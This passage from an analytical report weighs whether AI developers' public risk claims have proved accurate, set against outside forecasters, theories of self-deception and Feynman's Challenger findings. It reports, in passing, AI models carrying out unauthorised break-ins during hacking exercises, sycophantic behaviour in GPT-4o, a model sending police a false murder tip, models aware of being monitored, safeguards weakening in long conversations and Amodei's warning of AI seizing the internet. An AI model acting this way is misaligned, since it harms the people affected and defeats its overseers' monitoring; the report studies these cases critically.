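But much of this pattern follows from the definitions, because a wrong reassurance is almost always too optimistic and a wrong warning is usually too pessimistic. Comparing how often each kind of claim was wrong is more useful. Eight of the eleven reassurances were wrong, compared with four of the twelve warnings, including Anthropic's October warning, which was too mild. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time.

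Reassurances look worse here partly because of how the cases were found. The table contains reassurances that people had reason to examine, and leaves out dozens of system cards that put a model below a threshold and attracted no further attention. Adding 40 such claims, if all were correct, would lower the failure rate from 73% to 16%. The warnings have a similar but probably smaller problem, because people remember false alarms as well as true ones.

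The subject of a warning may matter more than its kind. All three pessimistic errors were about what people would do with AI (spread fake news, sway an election or make a weapon). Developers did better when they forecast what models would be able to do, especially in hacking. An ability leads to damage only if somebody wants to cause it, acquires the skill and reaches the target, and developers can't measure any of that in a laboratory.

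### Thousands of cases instead of 23

Larger samples avoid the problem of relying on famous cases, but they measure something cruder. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, researchers collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk and compared them with 869 incidents from a database built on news reports.

| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
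|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults in the model and seldom about people using it to do harm. The share of their mentions that concerned malicious use rose fourfold between 2022 and 2024, but only to 4%. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Academic researchers came closer, with malicious use making up 17% of the risks they listed, but this was still below its share of the incidents.

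OpenAI's lists of risks for GPT-2 and GPT-3 consisted almost entirely of malicious uses, the category that most developers on Hugging Face neglected. The few companies that publish long risk documents are therefore a poor guide to developers in general, who seem to have been too optimistic about misuse by not mentioning it.

That conclusion is tentative, partly because the figures are shares. A developer who writes at length about bias will appear to neglect other risks, even if they take misuse seriously. Most of the risk sections were also copies of one another, and the count of mentions includes the copies. The incidents come from all sorts of systems, including a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray, and many of those systems never had a card on Hugging Face.

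*Whose Risks Count?* fits the question more closely because it compared each of 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed beforehand. In about half of the cases, none of the companies had disclosed that type of risk. The researchers counted quite general statements as disclosures. When one of the two coders checked 94 matches between incidents and disclosures, only 46 of the passages described the harm for the same kind of system, and 26 of those were Tesla's warnings about crashes with its Autopilot driving software engaged. If that sample is typical, companies had specifically described only about a quarter of the incidents in advance.

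Both studies start from harms that happened, so they can only find missing warnings. They are good evidence that developers overlook a lot, but they don't measure how often developers exaggerate. A company could also get a perfect score by listing every conceivable risk, even though such a list wouldn't help anyone.

### Outsiders were slower to expect progress

Developers' forecasts need to be compared with those of outsiders, since the whole field may be hard to predict. Outsiders have forecast AI's abilities many times and have usually underestimated them.

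The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes 38 questions from 2022 that have since been settled. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI reached it in July 2025. The same participants overestimated progress in green technology, expecting far more progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air than took place. So their low forecasts for AI don't seem to reflect general caution.

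Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting experiment, which ran from 2021 to 2023, found the same tendency. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated AI's test scores. The pattern continued this year. METR measures the longest software task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts surveyed in April and May expected this figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

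In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to expect progress too soon. Todd thinks people would have forecast well by assuming that whatever company leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. However, Todd found that most forecasters, himself included, were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

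Outsiders have a weaker record on danger. Epoch AI graded 421 forecasters who predicted OpenAI's own risk ratings for 2025. Their median chances of an increase were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for biological and other weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Most of these forecasters were already worried about AI, with three quarters putting the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome from human-level AI above 10%.

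Epoch AI concluded that outside forecasters had underestimated how much models help people with biology. That conclusion is uncertain because it rests on OpenAI's decision to treat its models as High, which it made without definitive evidence. When outsiders predicted the result of a laboratory trial instead of a company's rating, they overestimated how much the models would help. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%.

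Developers and outsiders therefore look fairly similar on effects, where both have tended to expect too much too soon. Developers came closer on capability, and when they were wrong, they more often predicted abilities too early, as one would expect from people who can see the next model before everyone else. This gives little support to the idea that they invent dangerous abilities. The comparison doesn't help in judging developers' claims about whether their products are safe, because outsiders have made no comparable set of claims.

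A good short-term record may also be weak evidence of accuracy about the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

### Has the industry cried wolf?

Critics of the companies' warnings say the danger is always about to arrive and never does. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees a seven-year routine of "Scare, hype, release." He points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that several of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement went on to lead Anthropic. About two months after Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous to release, it began selling a version with added guardrails. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) lists predictions of mass unemployment and loss of control and writes that "none of that has come to pass". He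 also argues that such warnings distract people from everyday harms such as copyright theft.

The best defence of OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 is that it was early rather than wrong. Clark, who helped to write OpenAI's list of possible misuses, says that all of them eventually happened. But this defence needs a limit, because otherwise any failed warning could be excused by waiting longer. It works for GPT-2 and may yet work for Amodei, but it doesn't work for Altman, who was worried about a particular election that has now passed. Early warnings also have drawbacks even when the danger is real. People who prepared in 2019 prepared for the wrong model, and they may pay less attention next time.

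A second reply is that precautions change outcomes. The usual example is the year 2000 computer bug, which many people remembered as a false alarm because it did little damage after programmers had spent years repairing software. The argument is sound in general, but it doesn't excuse any of the three pessimistic errors in the table, because the scoring rule had already set aside any harm that precautions might have prevented. It applies better to Mythos. Marcus treats the sale as proof that the danger was exaggerated, but Anthropic sold a version with filters that it had not yet built in April, and kept the less restricted version for selected users.

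Some sceptics doubted the ability itself. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, fairly notes that Anthropic had already credited the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 serious flaws, so finding thousands was a difference of degree. The larger change was in exploiting flaws. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports Anthropic's figures from a test on Firefox flaws, in which Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The UK institute also found a large improvement in its tests.

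Jones's list has a different weakness. One of his targets is Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at about 10%, an estimate that nothing by October 2026 could have refuted. Jones also wrote that there was no evidence of AI improving itself, but four weeks later METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

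How much false alarms should reduce trust depends on which warnings are counted. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a company warns when it has good reason to, in which case 70% of its warnings come true on time, or that it warns whatever the evidence, in which case 30% do. If this person hears only about GPT-2, the 2024 elections and Amodei's forecast, their confidence that the company warns with good reason falls from 50% to 7%. If they also count the eight warnings in the table that came true, it rises to 99%. The 99% is too generous because several of the eight were easy to get right, like OpenAI's remark that emotional reliance needed study, but critics who cite only the famous failures are too harsh.

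### Or is it mostly noise?

Perhaps the errors have no direction because nobody can measure these things well. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, have shown how much a forecast's score can depend on how it is measured. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. On one measure of coding ability, progress was 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace, depending on whether they used a graph they had published with an error or a corrected one.

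Even a simple count gives different results depending on which predictions are included. The *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of the scenario's 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. The share rises to 87% (27 of 31) without the 22 that were still emerging or not yet testable.

Developers also face wide uncertainty about what their models can do. Better tools multiplied GPT-4 Turbo's score on a test involving software flaws, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varied greatly with the method. With this much uncertainty, honest analysts will often misjudge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

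Noise of this sort can explain some of the errors but probably not most of the safety failures. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. Nobody at Anthropic was monitoring the contractor traffic that ran without filters, and Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. In these cases the developer had no measurement at all. Random errors can fall either way, but a problem that nobody looks for will almost always be reported as absent. Poor measurement can therefore make developers too optimistic even when they don't wish to deceive anyone.

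It can also produce pessimism, as when the written biology tests made models look more useful to novices than they proved to be in a laboratory.

These explanations lead to different expectations for the next risk reports. If the errors are random, later corrections to a claim about the same models and period should lower the estimated risk about as often as they raise it, and should get smaller as the tests improve. If the direction depends on the kind of claim, developers will keep raising their estimates for current models, while warnings about complicated cyberattacks, weaknesses in encryption and faster AI research will come true late or in a milder form. If developers are too optimistic about everything, those warnings will prove too mild as well.

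If missing measurements are the main cause, the next serious correction will concern something the previous report did not test at all, such as a group of users outside the monitoring, rather than a recalculated number. Anthropic's three corrections so far, on the biological filters, the severity of its models' recklessness and the acceleration it noticed late, fit this explanation best, since the first two came from gaps in what the company was checking. All three raised the estimated risk. If corrections were equally likely to go either way, three would all go in the same direction one time in four. Even if eight of the next ten went the same way, p would be 0.11. With nine, it would be 0.02.

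## What can the pattern of errors show about self-deception?

When a developer wrongly tells the public that its product is safe, it may have deceived itself, lied, or lacked a test that would have shown the problem. Any of these would make its errors lean towards optimism. To tell them apart, we need to know what self-deception is and what other evidence it would leave.

### Two accounts of self-deception

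Philosophers have traditionally modelled self-deception on lying to someone else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*. A liar knows the truth and intentionally gets another person to believe the opposite. Doing this to oneself looks impossible, because the same person would have to both believe and disbelieve something, and fall for a trick while knowingly playing it.

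The philosopher Alfred Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argues that the model is wrong. Most self-deceivers never knew the truth. They wanted something to be true, and the wish affected how they handled the evidence. Mele gives four conditions that are together enough for someone to be self-deceived in coming to hold a belief:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant evidence in a biased way because of what they want.
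3. The biased treatment causes the belief.
4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

Mele thinks the fourth condition isn't always necessary, because people can search so selectively that the evidence they end up with favours the false belief. A company could do this by never running the test that might embarrass it.

Mele describes an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the evidence less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article didn't threaten, the difference was much smaller and went the other way. When the article described only modest dangers, the difference among women disappeared. Everyone had read the same information, so the most likely cause of the difference is the women's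 wish to be healthy. Mele sees no reason to suppose that the heavy consumers first believed the article and then talked themselves out of it.

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), the psychologist William von Hippel and the biologist Robert Trivers argue that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Liars can give themselves away, and lying takes mental effort. People who believe their own story avoid both problems, and they may also face less punishment if someone finds them out.

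Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes a later study, co-written by von Hippel, that supports this account. The researchers paid some people to present a man called Mark favourably and others to present him unfavourably. Participants processed the information about him in a biased way, convinced themselves, and then convinced others.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that a biased belief isn't self-deception unless the person also has an accurate one somewhere in their mind. In reply to an earlier version of Trivers's theory, Mele argues that a hidden true belief would be a handicap, because it might produce the same nervous signs as a conscious lie.

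Mele's self-deceivers lean towards believing what they wish were true, whereas von Hippel and Trivers's lean towards believing what they need others to believe, which may be unpleasant. On the latter account, a chief executive who has to persuade customers that today's product is safe and persuade politicians that tomorrow's will be dangerous could come to believe both sincerely.

### How a group comes to share a denial

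A company has no mind, so applying these accounts to one also requires explaining how its employees could come to share a self-deception. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou models how colleagues can all end up ignoring the same bad news.

Several people work on a project whose value per unit of effort is θ_H if things are going well and θ_L if they are not. Each person's payoff is θ × [α × own effort + (1 − α) × the others' average effort], so 1 − α measures how much each person's payoff depends on colleagues. Everyone gets the same news about the project. After bad news, each person can accept it and stop, or ignore it and carry on. Ignoring it wastes effort but makes the present more pleasant, because people enjoy looking forward to a good future.

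Whether denial spreads depends on θ_L. If it is positive, colleagues who carry on are still doing some good, which makes the bad news easier to face. If it is negative, they are making the disaster bigger. The truth becomes more painful, and everyone else has a stronger reason to look away. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". If q is the probability of good news, then a group whose members have a moderate taste for hopeful thoughts can settle into either shared realism or shared denial when

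(1 − q)(θ_H − θ_L) < (1 − α)(−θ_L)

Suppose there is a 90% chance of good news, and the project is worth 10 if things go well and −5 if they don't. Shared denial and shared realism can then both last if more than 30% of each person's payoff depends on colleagues. If the bad outcome is −20, that threshold falls to 15%. A worse potential disaster therefore makes it easier for a group whose members depend heavily on one another to get stuck in denial, although very bad news can also lead people to abandon it in a group whose members are less dependent.

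According to Bénabou, self-deception is most likely in ventures where people can't easily leave and the technology is complex, new, and usually profitable but has a small chance of disaster. The technology AI developers build fits this description well. Their researchers are less tied to the company because they can easily find other jobs, though many own shares in it.

Bénabou also describes evidence that distinguishes sincere belief from spin. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or financial analysts who covered other industries. People who know prices are about to collapse don't usually buy houses. The equivalent evidence about AI would be what staff do with their own shares, which outsiders mostly can't see.

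### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

Many critics think that developers exaggerate danger on purpose. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* reports one theory from critics, that talk of apocalypse distracts people from the damage AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares the industry with tobacco companies, whose executives agreed in December 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies do something very different by flooding the debate with future risks.

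Others think companies talk about danger to influence regulation. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, argues that executives want to scare lawmakers into passing rules that the companies help write and that burden smaller rivals. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute claims instead that talk of danger helps companies avoid regulation. Different companies could have different aims, but a critic has to specify one before the evidence can count for or against it. Otherwise, new regulation and no regulation would both seem to prove the theory.

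The explanations differ in what they predict.

| Explanation | Errors about current products | Errors about future dangers | Private view compared with public | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-deception (Mele) | Too reassuring | Too reassuring | The same | Explains it away |
| Self-deception (von Hippel and Trivers) | Too reassuring | Whatever the audience needs to hear | The same, at least consciously | Explains it away |
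| Deliberate spin | Too reassuring | Either way | More worried | Corrects it only when caught |
| Honest error | Either way, but too reassuring if nobody has a test | Either way | The same | Corrects it and improves the test |
| Danger as marketing | Exaggerate power, not faults | Too alarming | Less worried | Moves on to the next warning |
| Danger talk to win favourable rules | No clear direction | Too alarming | Less worried | Keeps asking for rules |

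A lean towards optimism doesn't show whether the cause was self-deception, spin or honest error due to missing tests. Suppose three-quarters of errors would be optimistic under each explanation. In the scored cases, nine of the 12 errors were optimistic, and the chance of that split would be 26% under all three. It would be 5% if errors were equally likely to go either way, so the split is modest evidence against pure chance, but it doesn't favour any of the three explanations. The other columns are more useful for telling them apart.

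### Errors that follow the company's interest

Some of the errors are what one would expect from wishful thinking. In July 2026, Anthropic blamed its models' break-ins more on a faulty set-up than on the models. In April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to users who liked the new GPT-4o than to testers who thought something was off, and went ahead with the launch. In both cases, the company had the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight, as Mele's account of self-deception requires. But we know about these cases because the convenient conclusion turned out to be wrong, and nobody lists the cases where it was right.

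Developers have also made choices that cost them money, such as withholding Mythos Preview from general sale. Critics can reply that this was good publicity, but both reassurances and warnings can be explained as self-interest, since reassurances help sell the product and warnings make it sound powerful. It is fairer to compare developers with people who have nothing to sell. In the laboratory trial on biology, virologists and superforecasters also expected AI to help novices more than it measurably did, so the developers' alarm there probably wasn't marketing.

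OpenAI's account of one episode is better evidence for the marketing theory. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the GPT-4 system card described alarming behaviour by the model without mentioning that people had prompted it and intervened. The article points out that companies publish system cards voluntarily, and suggests that a frightening one is better advertising than a company could buy. The omission made GPT-4 look more independent than it was, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

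### Checking bad news harder than good news

Bénabou describes two experiments in which people received several rounds of objective evidence about how their IQ ranked against other people's. They adjusted their beliefs too little after bad news and more accurately after good news. When the researchers assigned the ranks at random instead of by IQ, this difference disappeared.

A company can do something similar without anyone cheating. Suppose a borderline model passes a noisy safety test half the time. If the company accepts every pass but reruns every failure once, the model will pass 75% of the time. Each rerun may be sensible, since failures often come from broken tests.

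The clearest example in the record is Anthropic's February 2026 staff survey, where the company followed up only on answers that implied more risk. An innocent explanation is that people tend to check surprising answers, and Anthropic expected reassuring ones. For Mele, this does not rule out self-deception, because a wish can trigger the ordinary habit of looking for confirmation without anyone noticing.

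Anthropic has also looked for bad news, by widening its search for break-ins and reviewing the contractor conversations that had run without filters. But both searches came after something had gone wrong, and it had found neither the missing filters nor the January break-in during the months when everything seemed fine. The evidence therefore leans towards uneven scrutiny, but it comes from one company, which published enough detail for others to notice the pattern.

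### Softer in public than in private

If developers had fooled themselves, their private documents should be as reassuring as their public ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's private report on how much AI was speeding up its research was less reassuring than the public version. That difference is evidence of spin or careless simplification rather than self-deception, though it isn't strong evidence of spin, because Anthropic gave METR the private version.

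Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, gave a similar account when he resigned the next month. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

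Coxon had just quit in protest, and neither he nor Marks gave figures. But Marks still worked at the company, and both accounts contradict the marketing theory, under which executives should be calmer in private than in public. The accounts are consistent with a subtler version, in which sincere fear happens to be good for business, so nobody at the company has much reason to examine it.

Pinker's requirement that self-deception involve an accurate belief alongside the false one is easier for a company to meet than for a person. One team can write down a worrying estimate while another publishes a comforting one, and nobody has to believe both. From outside, this would look like self-deception even if every employee were honest with themselves.

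### Corrections, alarming findings and invited critics

Developers have corrected many of their errors, which is hard to explain if they are in denial. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of the break-ins after about six weeks. It also raised its February rating for known biological and chemical weapons, although it had found no harm. OpenAI published a long account of its mistake with a GPT-4o update within days of withdrawing it. xAI did worse. Its second Grok scandal came less than eight weeks after it promised to prevent another.

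Anthropic's missing filters and its unnoticed break-ins both came from activity that nobody was monitoring properly. Long conversations weakened the safeguards in ChatGPT, as they had earlier in Bing. These repeated failures suggest that the companies fixed particular faults without asking where else the same faults might occur. Overwork could explain this just as well as denial could.

Some disclosures also make poor marketing. Finding thousands of software flaws makes a model look impressive, but sending the police a false tip about a murder doesn't, and neither does leaving safety filters off for eleven months. Admissions like these hurt a company, though they also earn it trust, and a company that admits small faults may find it easier to reassure people about large ones.

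Anthropic has also warned investors about risks. Its October filing for a stock market listing devoted 93 of its 335 pages to them, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). The law requires companies to disclose risks, and a long list helps protect them from lawsuits, so the length shows little about candour. The content is more informative. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and concedes that it is hard to assess whether models are safe, partly because they can be aware of being monitored (The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026). But Ortutay notes that it also presents the listing as a step towards reducing those risks, so the danger also serves as a reason to buy the shares.

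Inviting critics is a stronger sign of good faith. On Bénabou's model, an organisation might do this in advance because its members know they will all want to ignore bad news when it arrives. METR's reviews partly work this way, but Anthropic could veto one and redacted most of the best evidence from another. According to the Nairobi Law Monthly, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute.

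None of this rules out self-deception, because people can be clear-sighted about most things and still fool themselves about one. The best candidate is a developer's belief that it is more responsible than its rivals, which developers can hardly test. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Marks also said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors and partly because of commercial pressure. If several companies each believe they are the most responsible, at most one is right. Mele cites a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. But one company may be the most responsible, and it would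 not be deceiving itself in thinking so.

### Safe now, dangerous later

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that he also called the risk from present models low. He was worried about AI improving itself, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

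The post appeared weeks before a listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a public relations disaster or deliberate fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Telling investors that the company had no plan for its most important problem would be strange marketing. People with less to gain have given similar figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor reported. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers described by Nolan, the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. This agreement suggests that Hubinger was sincere, but it is weaker evidence that he was right, because researchers in one field read the same arguments.

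His two estimates are consistent. A risk that starts at 0.1% a year and grows by about half each year reaches about 1% in the seventh year and 3.5% in the tenth, adding up to roughly 10% over the decade. Developers also have some reason to see danger before others do. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future ones months in advance.

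But "dangerous later, safe now" is also a very convenient position for a developer. It lets the company sell today's model while sounding responsible about the next one, and it places the danger in systems nobody can test yet. The position also depends on how one assigns the risk. If today's models help build the dangerous ones sooner, some of the later danger should be attributed to today's models. Anthropic rates the risk from automated research separately, which covers part of this problem, and in August that rating was also "low".

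The position is reasoned if its holder will say when "later" has arrived. Anthropic's record here is moderately encouraging. It raised its misalignment rating in August, and in November it announced that it had met its threshold for accelerating research, based on expected progress. The companies' actions are less consistent. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, but that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

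According to Ortutay, Amodei warned in September 2026 that in as little as six months to a year, an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize the whole internet. If models with that ability are on sale in September 2027 and their developers still rate the risk "low" without a strong new argument, their claim that the models are "safe now" will seem to come from habit rather than judgement.

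### The Challenger estimates

The best-documented comparison comes from spaceflight. In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

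Feynman could check the engineers' and managers' estimates against history. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% on the engineers' estimate and 0.025% on the managers', so a loss was almost 900 times as likely if the engineers were right. NASA later lost a second shuttle, for a total of two losses in 135 flights.

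Feynman also documented how officials had handled the warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on earlier flights, which the design did not allow for. In one case the erosion went at most a third of the way through the radius of the seal. Tests showed that a seal failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman answered that erosion was a sign that something was wrong, so nobody could infer safety from it.

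NASA loosened its rules for the engines too. Engineers had originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, when it had already found a crack. Officials then defended the system by counting only a complete fracture as a failure. Feynman wrote that such changes came "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments", because engineers couldn't meet the original standards and keep to the launch schedule.

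Some similar things have happened in AI. METR was partly reassured about Claude Opus 4.6 because it had been on sale for weeks without a major incident, much as earlier flights reassured NASA's officials. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk in 2025, though it said other policies would cover it. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research in 2026, but the new wording covers dramatic acceleration as well as the replacement of researchers, so it isn't clearly looser.

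Still, the Challenger evidence was much better. Two groups at NASA had estimated the probability of the same event, and their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. Anthropic's ratings are verbal, and nobody outside the company knows what ratings its engineers would have given. NASA had thousands of rocket flights to compare with, while AI developers have no history of similar systems failing catastrophically. Any erosion of the seals violated their design standard, but there is no agreed standard for how often a model may misbehave in a test. Feynman could also interview engineers and managers and read NASA's flight reviews, and he was writing after the disaster.

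The disagreement at NASA also fits wishful thinking, since the managers, who had to defend the programme, saw the least danger. If Marks is right, Anthropic's senior staff see more danger than their colleagues do. In Bénabou's model, beliefs spread down from leaders, so the senior staff's concern is evidence against a shared denial of the long-run danger, though not against overconfidence in the current product.

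Feynman concluded that officials had "fooled themselves" into thinking they understood the erosion of the seals. But even with all this evidence, he did not decide whether managers believed their figure of 1 in 100,000. They may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they hardly communicated with their own engineers.
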